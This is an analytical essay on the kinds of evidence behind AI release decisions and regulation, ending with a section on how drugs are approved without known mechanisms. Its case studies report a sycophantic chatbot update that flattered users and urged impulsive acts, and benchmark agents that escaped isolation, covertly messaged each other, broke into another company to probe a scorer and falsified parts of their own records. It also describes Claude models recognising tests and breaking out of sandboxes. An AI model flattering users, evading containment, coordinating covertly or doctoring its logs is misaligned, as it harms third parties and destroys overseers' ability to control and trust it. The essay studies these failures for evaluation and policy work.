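Chatbots have no equivalent of a crash report, and their developers may not know which failures to count. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

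The update had passed OpenAI's usual checks. It did well on test questions covering mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users and with how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new version to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the users with the new version seemed to like it.

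After long conversations with the model, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were thinking of its tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI's published guidelines discourage sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers, and it decided to rely on the numbers.

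OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon complained, and according to Willison (2025) the model's new personality received wide press coverage. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to changes in training, though it calls this an early assessment. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often give a thumbs-up to agreeable replies. This and several other changes had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

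The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this because, like the training, it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. A model that had learned to win approval in training would naturally win it in the test too. The expert testers judged the model differently, so their vague doubts were more valuable than OpenAI realised.

Konrad and colleagues cite OpenAI's withdrawal of a sycophantic model as evidence that flaws in human feedback can reach a product. It is weaker evidence for inspecting a model's internals, because the model concealed nothing and scoring a few dozen conversations for flattery could have exposed the fault. Inspectors might have found it in the activations, but like testers, they would have had to think of looking for it. OpenAI's remedies were behavioural. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to block a release if testers' impressions are bad, even when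 the measurements look good.

### Agents that left their test environment

The failures of 2026 were more serious. In July, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of their ability to exploit security flaws in software. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in an isolated environment. Some safeguards were switched off so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. Some agents reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says they copied four private code repositories and used another company's customer application as a base. Later in July, agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

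OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and considered it sound, but the agents found flaws that nobody knew about. ExploitGym measured how many tasks the agents could solve, not what they would do when they couldn't solve one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in the messages they secretly exchanged.

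The agents' earlier behaviour, which nobody had set up as a test, gave the best forecast. On 8 May, during training, an agent with an impossible task tried to reach the internet. Within days, other agents were leaving one another messages, and in late May an internal team saw the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym but advised that the run could continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new channel for messages the next day.

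OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. In both accounts, evidence was available, but the people who could have stopped the tests did not use it.

The agents communicated, so their tens of thousands of runs cannot be counted as independent trials when calculating a failure rate. After one agent found a way into Hugging Face and told the others, hundreds joined in. To show from its record alone that fewer than one such round of tests in 1,000 ends in a break-in, a developer would need about 3,000 rounds without a break-in, however many agents took part in each.

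### What the logs and the written reasoning explained

OpenAI invited investigators from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) based *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* mainly on about 1,300 records of agents' actions and written reasoning, and on a copy of the agents' messages to each other. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message channel and about 700 had joined the attack.

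The action logs showed what the agents did but left their aims unclear. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that they had broken into another company to look for answers to the benchmark. After reading the agents' written reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most were trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked. Many already had a way to produce correct answers but expected the scorer to check their records and reject any answer obtained by cheating. The scorer OpenAI used made no such check, and nobody could have worked out from the actions alone that the agents had attacked the company to get round one.

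The two explanations overlap. An AI model classified the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It judged that the main motive was to get information about the scorer for about 60 of them, and to get answers or other agents' records for about 30. OpenAI's August account still describes looking up solutions as a main cause.

The written reasoning also showed that some agents knew they were exceeding their task. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized". Others read the messages, described the activity as unethical and refused to take part. Agents running the same model could join the attack or refuse, so searching the model's weights for a tendency to attack might not have predicted what any one agent would do. An inspector would also have had to study how the model processed the messages an agent received.

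These sources also have weaknesses. At least 20% of the agents in the sample showed interest in altering their records, and about 7% succeeded in falsifying small parts of them. The investigators found only obvious trials and could have missed subtler ones. They also had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not run the main model, an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so they could not test whether it would behave differently in another situation.

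Activations could have provided a useful check here, because an agent that falsifies the record of its actions doesn't change the activations that produced them. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested on agents with secret tasks were designed for a similar problem, but someone has to run them while the agent is acting. OpenAI already had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but had not turned them on for these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had used what it learned about the agents' actions to improve its monitors.

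The underlying cause is less certain. OpenAI searched old training records and found that cheating and forbidden communication had become more common as training went on. It believes that the agents' habit of communicating came from exercises that taught them to work together. METR wants independent investigators to examine such questions. According to The Decoder, these include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. The outside investigation of July's events did not cover these questions. Knowing the mechanism could be very useful here, because a developer that misidentifies the cause may train away the visible behaviour and leave its source in place.

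OpenAI has since built a test of how readily its models attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. It found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when a model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The July events are therefore weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour. They show what these models could do without those protections, and developers often test models without them.

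### When a record of use is enough

| | Waymo's cars | GPT-4o update | OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of the task | High: driving on city streets in five areas | Low: conversation on any subject | Low: agents abandoned their assigned tasks for new ones |
| Time until the failure was clear | Usually immediate | About three days | About ten weeks from the first signs |
| Can people accept a single failure? | Yes, if failures are rarer than with human drivers | Usually, though one bad reply can harm a vulnerable user | No, if one failure can compromise another company |

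Waymo's record is persuasive because its task is stable, so past miles are evidence about future ones, and because crashes are hard to overlook. People also already accept some crashes from human drivers, which gives Waymo a standard to beat. Public use of GPT-4o served mainly to reveal that something was wrong. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, but only after the public had in effect tested it. With the agents, waiting for a long record would have meant accepting more break-ins, so the developer needed to act on early signs and to have monitors and barriers in place before any failures occurred.

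A hospital tool that drafts replies to patients has a fairly stable task, but its failures are much harder to see than a car crash. A patient whose reply omits an urgent warning does not know that anything is missing, and the clinician who sent it may never hear what happened next. A year without complaints would be poor evidence that the drafts were safe. For a useful record, the hospital would have to check a random sample of the replies it sends, follow up some of the patients and note which version of the model wrote each draft. It would also need to decide in advance how many omissions would make it stop using the tool, so that nobody had to weigh a colleague's unease against encouraging figures later.

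## How developers and lawmakers use each kind of evidence

Developers usually release each major model with a system card, a report on what the model can do, what risks it poses and how they tested it. Anthropic's cards are especially useful here because the company has inspected its models' internals as part of its release assessments since 2025. Comparing the cards shows which conclusions inspection has affected and which still come from behavioural evidence.

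### Suppressing test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in tests, but it often said it was being tested. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were partly due to this. Anthropic could investigate further than an outside evaluator because it could alter the model's activations.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what the researchers did. They used 100 invented scenarios called honeypots, which tempt a model to misbehave by giving it a motive and an opportunity. In one, the model has leaked company techniques to students, a compliance scan is about to expose this, and a maintenance window would let it delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none of the 100 scenarios and mentioned being tested in more than 80. The researchers then took these steps:

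1. They collected 14 directions in the activations that seemed related to recognising tests. Ten were sparse autoencoder features, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, for example one describing a conversation with a user and one describing a simulated conversation for testing.
2. They subtracted one direction at a time from the activations while the model worked, which is steering in reverse.
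3. They counted how often the model misbehaved and how often it mentioned a test.
4. They repeated the procedure with ten randomly chosen features, in case any strong disturbance would make the model misbehave.

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 1% to 5% of the scenarios and at most in 8% or 9%. Suppressing random features never did. In the scenario with the leaked files, the model originally refused to delete anything and did not mention a test. When the researchers suppressed one of the testing directions, it deleted the files. Recognising a test may therefore have affected the model's behaviour even when it did not mention one.

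The effect varied between tests:

| Test | Replies mentioning a test | Misbehaviour normally | Misbehaviour after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the honeypots and over 40% of the sabotage scenarios. With only 100 honeypots, the difference between 9% and 11% could easily be chance, but the difference on sabotage is too large to be chance. Anthropic also tried suppression on a version of Sonnet 4.5 from partway through training, and misbehaviour rose much more, in some cases above Sonnet 4's rate. Anthropic concluded that test recognition probably explained some of the improvement during training, but that the model had also become better behaved in ways that did not depend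 on recognising tests.

The scenarios were contrived and the researchers chose the steering strength by trial and error, so the 0% and 9% figures do not estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use. Steering may have damaged the model's reasoning, or the directions may have carried some information about ethics as well as tests. Anthropic considers the second explanation less likely but cannot rule it out. Suppressing one direction may also leave the model with other ways of recognising a test, so the true effect could be larger.

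To see whether the features mattered without steering, the researchers ran the earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot. Among replies that did not mention a test, four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Anthropic says it does not yet understand the mechanism. It adds that the model was not necessarily scheming, since recognising a test might remind it of its ethical principles.

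The experiment was therefore a behavioural test of an altered network. The researchers found and changed directions in the network and watched what the model did, much as the sandbagging investigators trained their models on a correct answer and watched the score. The researchers needed white-box access but not an explanation of how the network worked. Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of safety evaluations before release. It also said that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would not be enough, and that Anthropic needed to see the model act in fully realistic, high-stakes situations.

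### How inspection became routine

Anthropic kept using the method. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* (Yalvaçer) describes how the company looked in Claude Mythos Preview's activations for signs that the model recognised a test without saying so, and then tried suppressing that recognition. This was an established procedure by Claude Opus 4.7, in April 2026. Anthropic also used features linked to deception, cheating and other concerns to pick out training transcripts for people to review. In this role, inspection only has to point reviewers to suspicious transcripts, which they can judge for themselves.

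The Opus 4.7 results were less reassuring than those for Sonnet 4.5. All Things How reports that the model mentioned being tested in under 1% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural audit, though more often in a test of destructive actions. Suppressing its internal recognition of tests increased deception more than it had in earlier models. The low rate of remarks about testing was therefore a poor guide to how much recognising a test affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

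In each case, Anthropic mainly learned from inspection how far to trust its behavioural tests. Checking tests in this way is a narrower and more achievable goal than Amodei's brain scan.

Google DeepMind has made a similar move, which Seth and Sankarapu describe as a shift from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to "pragmatic" interpretability. Neel Nanda and colleagues set out this approach in December 2025. Researchers judge a technique by whether it does a useful job better than the alternatives, and sparse autoencoders often failed that test when compared with simple probes. Seth and Sankarapu count the shift as part of a retreat from verification. But the suppression experiments would meet the pragmatic standard, and they affected a release assessment although nobody could explain the mechanism. The shift does give up, at least for now, the hope of an explanation complete enough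 to support an absence claim.

### What recent release decisions rested on

Several of Anthropic's 2026 decisions relied on comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded overall that the model did not advance beyond the abilities of the company's most capable model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 noted that the company had already judged the more capable Claude Fable 5 to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new concerning properties. Such comparisons save work, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to the assessments that rely on it.

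A LessWrong critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, notes that the evaluators that judged the model came largely from the same family of models, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Separately written programs have a similar weakness. The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimated test recognition and that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever the model does not write down. It concludes that some of the verdicts are too confident, but does not conclude that the model is unsafe.

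Anthropic raised its overall estimate of alignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August 2026. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, not to a finding about a model's internals.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, keeps the estimate at "low". The announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), bases its main claim about alignment on an automated audit that puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. The company had widened its tests to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations modelled on real incidents. The kinds of evidence behind the main conclusions in these documents differ:

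| Conclusion | Main evidence given | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising tests partly explains Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour | Suppressing directions in its activations | Internal intervention, measured by behaviour |
| Sonnet 5 can largely tell tests from real use | Its internal representations | Internal |
| Opus 5.5 cannot substitute for the scarce expertise needed to make novel biological or chemical weapons | Ability tests and comparison with Mythos 5.1 | Behavioural |
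| Opus 5.5 has not doubled the pace of Anthropic's AI development | Company measurements, with consistent results from outside tests | Records of use and behavioural |
| Opus 5.5 has the best alignment score so far | Automated audit | Behavioural |
| Alignment risk is "low" rather than "very low" | Incidents during evaluations | Record of incidents |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stricter safeguards in Fable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to confine the model. Most tasks could be solved only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials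 from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

The drop from 21% is a large improvement, but both 5.2 models also stated more often than any other recent Claude model that they might be in a test. The drop could mean that Mythos 5.2 stays within its limits more reliably, that it recognises the test more often, or both. Running the same scenarios with test recognition suppressed would help to separate these explanations. Anthropic acknowledges that the models' suspicion makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict, and says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability research.

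Inspecting a model's internals could not settle every dispute about its release. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepts the "low" rating but disagrees with Anthropic's finding that the new model does not cross a threshold for speeding up AI research. He cites an estimate by METR that AI was accelerating Anthropic's research by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The estimate concerned a different internal model, which he considers close in ability. The speed of a company's research is a fact about the company, so examining the model's activations would not reveal it.

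More broadly, he complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by impression whether a threshold has been crossed. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the participants' work without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that this did not justify the next risk level, but asks what number would have. Choosing a threshold in advance would make the decision easier to check with either kind of evidence.

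### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case, like the one Waymo prepares for each release, explicitly links each claim to its evidence. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 largely follows this form. It argues first from prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and the incentives that training creates. It then claims that the alignment assessment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and that the model could not have undermined that assessment.

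The third claim is included because of the argument from identical outputs. Anthropic supports it partly by pointing to the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, and also considers how realistic the tests were and how well the model recognised them. The support from limited reliability will weaken as models improve. Evidence from activations could then become more important, because a model that can control its answers may be less able to control every internal sign of what it is doing.

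A developer can also base a safety case on the barriers and monitors around a model, without making a claim about the model's goals. Seth and Sankarapu cite a proposal by Korbak and colleagues for this kind of safety case, which is based on AI control. Testers can attack the barriers and monitors directly, but the argument fails if the model finds a way through them, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

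### What the laws ask for

Lawmakers have mostly asked for tests, documents and incident reports. According to Konrad and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act regulates high-risk uses through risk management, documentation, human oversight and monitoring after release. Developers can meet such requirements without explaining how a network computes its answers.

Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, standards and voluntary frameworks and classified the access that each one's accepted evidence assumes. Only California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, assumed full white-box access. They give these classifications, among others:

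| Instrument | Evidence it accepts | Can outsiders verify the claims? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | Behavioural tests and documents | Partly |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Behavioural tests | Partly |
| California's SB 53 | Behavioural tests and documents | Not with the access they now have |
| Singapore's AI Verify | Behavioural tests | Yes for bias and robustness; only partly for hidden objectives |

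According to one summary, SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a report on how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. It dropped SB 1047's requirements for a third-party safety determination and a means of shutting a model down.

Seth and Sankarapu rate SB 53 as unverifiable because they think its reports make sense only if developers can show that their models lack hidden objectives and precursors to a loss of control. They list this as an implicit assumption, separate from the law's explicit requirements, and accept that a company can comply without showing it. Their table also gives SB 53 and Article 55 the same level of required evidence but different ratings. The gap they find is therefore largely between what they think a risk assessment should establish and what an outsider can check. Their worry about how people will read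 the reports is reasonable, but it doesn't show that California's legislature required developers to prove that their models lack these features.

Article 14 of the AI Act says that the people overseeing a system should be able to "correctly interpret" its output, but it sets no standard for how accurate an explanation must be. A company could therefore supply a saliency map that barely depends on the network's weights and so explains very little about how the network works.

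Laws on particular uses of AI require other things. Konrad and colleagues note that American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, that New York City requires a bias audit for automated hiring tools, and that operators of driverless cars must report certain crashes. A lender's reasons, such as too short a credit history, let an applicant correct a mistake or challenge the decision. These reasons explain the decision but need not describe the activations or circuits behind it.

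### Two proposals from May 2026

Seth and Sankarapu want laws to distinguish claims that behavioural evidence can support, such as limits on bias, from claims that something is absent from a system, which they say also need internal evidence.

They propose a voluntary trial. A developer would claim that its model reliably does something in a stated context, such as refusing to give detailed help with biological weapons. Besides the usual refusal rates, it would supply three pieces of internal evidence:

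- a probe that predicts from the activations whether a prompt calls for a refusal;
- an activation-patching result that identifies the parts without which the model refuses much less often;
- a comparison from before and after safety training, to show that the relevant direction or circuit developed during that training.

An independent verifier would reproduce the results inside a sealed computing environment, so the developer would not have to hand over the weights. The verifier or another independent body would set minimum standards in advance, including an AUC of at least 0.95 for the probe. The verifier would publish the outcome even if it could not reproduce the results. Computing time would also be fixed, perhaps at one day on a single high-end chip.

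The three methods are meant to make up for each other's weaknesses. Patching, for instance, would show whether the parts involved affect the refusal, which a probe cannot. Seth and Sankarapu admit that all three could still mislead, and that a developer might train a model to pass them. They think the probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion weights. For the largest models, full patching and the comparison with the model before safety training are still not feasible in a sealed environment.

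The trial would not test the claims that motivated it. A tester can observe whether a model refuses to help with weapons, but a set of test cases cannot settle whether the model has a hidden objective, and Seth and Sankarapu exclude claims that cannot be settled this way. The exception is if someone first builds models with known objectives to test the method on. Even then, the probe may struggle to meet the standard, since the main probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried on planted goals typically fell short of it.

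Konrad and colleagues focus on the decision to use a system rather than on a property of the model. They use the term "open-box fallacy" for treating an explanation of the mechanism as the decisive condition for deployment. One of their reasons is that a model's ability can vary sharply between similar tasks. In an experiment they cite, consultants who used AI did better on many tasks but were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to reach a correct answer on one complex management problem. Permission should therefore cover a particular use, so a hospital's permission to draft messages with a model would not let it use the model to make diagnoses.

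Their second reason is that societies already authorise experts without understanding how their brains produce each judgement. A surgeon has to pass examinations and work under supervision, and she can be sued or lose her licence. Konrad and colleagues would require six things of an AI deployment: a defined use, outputs that someone can independently check, monitoring, a responsible person or organisation, a way for affected people to appeal, and a procedure for withdrawing permission. Each gets a score of 1 if it is present and adequately documented and 0 if not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

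VC = min(v₁, v₂, …, v₆)

A hospital that had everything except a plan for withdrawing its drafting tool would have an average score of 0.83, but its result would be 0, so it could not use the tool. The rule is demanding. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which only 62 had documents that included a prospective study of performance after release, so the other 630 might fail because of monitoring alone.

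The comparison with surgeons is weaker for hidden objectives, because people have long experience of what motivates surgeons and how they respond to losing a licence, but much less of what training may produce in a model. A faulty model can also affect far more patients than a faulty surgeon, because copies of it can work in thousands of hospitals at once.

### Where the two proposals still conflict

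The two papers are compatible on most of what a hospital needs to know. Both teams would accept behavioural tests of how often a drafting tool omits urgent warnings, and Konrad and colleagues would add continued checks of the drafts and a named person who can stop the tool's use. Both also agree that inspection may be the most direct way to find deceptive objectives. Seth and Sankarapu don't claim that internal evidence can replace testing or that it is ready to become compulsory.

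They differ on how much weight to give that internal signal. Konrad and colleagues say it is necessary where nothing else is reliable, but they would not require it in every case, because understanding a model does not mean being able to correct it. They cite the 53-point gap that Basu and colleagues report, but that gap is overstated. A more basic weakness in the argument is that detection can be useful even when correction fails, because a regulator who finds a hidden objective can refuse permission without knowing how to remove it.

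Monitoring and withdrawal work well when failures are visible and people can recover from them, as with the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but they help less against a model that behaves well until it can do serious damage. A system that requires permission for each use could also miss what happens before a model has customers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, so a rule for deployments would have covered the break-in only if it treated internal testing as a use that needs permission. Seth and Sankarapu's checks would take place before release, but a probe for refusals might not have warned anyone about the attack.

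The papers also differ on what to do when nobody can check a claim well enough. Konrad and colleagues would not let the system act on its own in consequential work, though it could still advise a named person who remained responsible. Seth and Sankarapu would have the law narrow the claims that developers must support, so that weak evidence is not treated as proof. They leave open whether a developer should be allowed to release the system anyway.

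## How medicine approves drugs whose mechanism is unknown

Drug regulators often have to decide whether patients should rely on a treatment that nobody can fully explain. They usually accept a well-run experiment on patients as proof that a drug works, whether or not anyone knows how. Knowing the mechanism helps researchers choose which drugs to test and helps doctors use them, but doctors relying on such knowledge have also prescribed drugs that killed patients.

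### From the laboratory to the pharmacy

A drug usually goes through these stages:

1. Researchers look for a candidate. They may start from a target, usually a protein that seems to drive a disease, and search for a molecule that acts on it. Or they may try many substances on cells or animals and keep those that help, without knowing the target.
2. They study the candidate in the laboratory and in animals, to see whether it is poisonous and whether it has the effect they hoped for.
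3. In phase I, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can find safe doses.
4. In phase II, up to a few hundred patients take it, and researchers look for early signs of benefit.
5. In phase III, hundreds or thousands of patients join trials that compare the drug with an existing treatment or a placebo (a dummy treatment).
6. A regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews the results and decides whether the benefits outweigh the risks.
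7. After approval, the company and the regulator watch for harms that the trials missed.

In *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Teslo describes early trials as mainly for learning how a drug behaves in people, and phase III as mainly for confirming that it works. Surveillance has to continue after approval because even phase III trials are too small to reveal rare harms. By the 3/n rule, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none of them suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

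### What each part of a trial rules out

Suppose 60% of patients who take a new drug recover within a month. The drug may have cured them, but there are other possible explanations, which phase III trials are designed to exclude.

| Part of the design | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|
| Control group | The patients would have recovered anyway |
| Randomisation | The patients who took the drug were healthier to begin with |
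| Blinding | Patients felt better because they expected to, or doctors judged them too hopefully |

A control group consists of similar patients who don't receive the drug. If 60% of them recover too, the drug probably did nothing.

Randomisation means assigning patients to the two groups by chance. If researchers matched the groups deliberately, they could do so only for factors they knew to be important, such as age and smoking. Chance tends to even out known and unknown differences alike, provided the groups are large. If half of all patients smoke, the share of smokers will typically differ by about 20 percentage points between two groups of 10, but by only about 2 points between two groups of 1,000.

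In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the doctors who assess them know who is taking the drug. Blinding can fail if the drug has obvious side effects. The failure does little harm when the trial counts deaths, but it can ruin a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, since patients who know they are taking the drug may try harder.

If the two groups in a trial differ only in whether they received the drug, then the drug must have caused any difference in their recovery. This inference doesn't require knowing what the drug does inside the body. Wilde (2023), in *The EBM+ movement*, quotes the ethicist Richard Ashcroft's observation that researchers can apparently run a successful trial while knowing little or nothing about how the disease or the drug works, and even with false theories about them.

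The philosopher John Worrall objects that patients in a trial are usually randomised only once, so the result may be unlucky, and that so many factors could affect recovery that at least one is likely to be unevenly distributed. He is right, but these imbalances affect the trial's result only through their combined effect, and the usual statistical tests already allow for how large that effect is likely to be by chance. The tests do not allow for faults in how people ran the trial, such as many patients dropping out.

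### What American law asks for

To approve a drug, the FDA needs substantial evidence of effectiveness. The law defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that "the drug will have the effect it purports or is represented to have". The definition does not require an explanation of how the drug works.

For decades the FDA normally expected two successful trials before approving a drug. Since 1997, Congress has allowed it to accept one trial with confirmatory evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. In February 2026 two of the FDA's leaders, Martin Makary and Vinay Prasad, announced that this standard would become the default. AJMC reports that the change will mostly affect drugs for common diseases, because the FDA already approved many drugs for cancer and rare diseases on a single trial.

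Makary and Prasad's reasons included better knowledge of mechanisms, which, as Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) summarises their case, can supply some of the assurance that a second trial used to give. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance published in June, explains the connection. The chance that a positive result is wrong depends partly on how likely the drug was to work before the trial began:

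P(useless | positive trial) = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + wπ]

Here π is the probability, before the trial, that the drug works, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and w is the chance that a working drug passes. A common value for α is 0.025. If w is 0.9 and the trials are independent, the results are:

| Chance beforehand that the drug works | Chance that it is useless after one positive trial | After two positive trials |
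|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7% | 0.08% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 73% | 7% |

Relying on a single trial is therefore fairly safe when researchers already had good reason to believe the drug would work, but not when it seemed unlikely to. The draft accordingly says that the usual value of α may be too lenient when nobody understands the disease or the drug well. It adds that two trials of different designs may be more convincing than two identical ones, which can share a flaw.

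Mechanistic evidence has a limited role in the draft. The FDA generally expects strong confirmatory evidence to come from other controlled trials, for example of the same drug in a closely related disease. If the single trial is highly persuasive, earlier and weaker evidence may be enough to confirm it. Laboratory evidence about the mechanism can serve as confirmation in some serious conditions, such as a disease caused by one faulty gene whose effects the drug corrects, but the trial is still required.

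### Drugs that nobody can fully explain

*Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2022) quotes the label of Provigil (modafinil), a drug that keeps people awake: "The mechanism(s) through which modafinil promotes wakefulness is unknown." An older label, *Provigil PI*, describes the "precise" mechanism as unknown and compares the drug's effects to those of amphetamine, so pharmacologists knew something about how it acts.

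Metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes, is another example. *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* says the drug's mechanism is still unclear, although it entered clinical trials in the 1980s. The review also says companies can sometimes shorten or skip phase II if they understand a drug's mechanism well.

Zittrain calls it "intellectual debt" when people use an answer now and hope to find the explanation later. His example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897 and, by his account, explained in 1995. But whether a mechanism counts as known depends on how much detail one wants, and the explanation of aspirin came in steps. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation, and later researchers worked out how it blocks the enzyme that makes them.

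Drugs with unknown mechanisms are hard to count. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* classified 583 drugs that the FDA approved between 2013 and 2023, and listed the mechanisms of 49, about one in twelve, as "unclear". The share could be higher under a stricter definition of a known mechanism, because a drug can count as an enzyme inhibitor, the largest class, even if nobody knows why inhibiting that enzyme relieves the disease.

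### The heart drugs that raised deaths

After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with these extra beats are more likely to die suddenly, and the beats can turn into a fatal loss of rhythm. In the 1980s doctors reasoned that suppressing the extra beats would save lives, and they widely prescribed drugs that did so.

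The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this reasoning. *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* describes how researchers assigned patients who had survived a heart attack to encainide, flecainide, moricizine or a placebo. The trial's 1991 report covered the first two drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking either drug had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5%). The drugs had caused about one extra death for every 21 patients who took them.

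The doctors were right that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but their account left out what else the drugs might do to a damaged heart. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to scarring and to parts of the heart that still lacked blood.

Cowley and colleagues had seen the same pattern in an earlier, smaller trial. They gave 48 patients with suspected heart attacks a similar drug, lorcainide, and 47 a placebo. Six weeks later, among the patients they could still examine, 2 of 24 on lorcainide and 13 of 34 on the placebo had severe rhythm disturbances. But 9 patients on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 on the placebo. The researchers concluded that lorcainide was effective against arrhythmia, and noted that they had not designed the study to measure survival. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* uses the trial to warn against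 comparing only the patients who remain at the end, since those who died may have had the worst disturbances.

Extra heartbeats were a **surrogate endpoint**, a measurement used in place of an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Surrogates make trials shorter and cheaper, but they depend on a correct understanding of how the measurement relates to the outcome. In its draft, the FDA prefers direct measures where they are feasible. It allows a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit only for accelerated approval, a faster route with its own conditions.

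People can also apply a trial's results too broadly. According to *Reappraising Use of Flecainide*, guidelines extended the warnings from patients like those in the trial to people with almost any structural heart disease, without data on that wider group. Patients whose arrhythmia begins above the ventricles may face much less risk. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs* describes a study that compared 236 such patients on flecainide with 154 patients from a research clinic and found no significant difference in survival over six years. The study was small and not randomised, so it can't rule out a modest increase in deaths.

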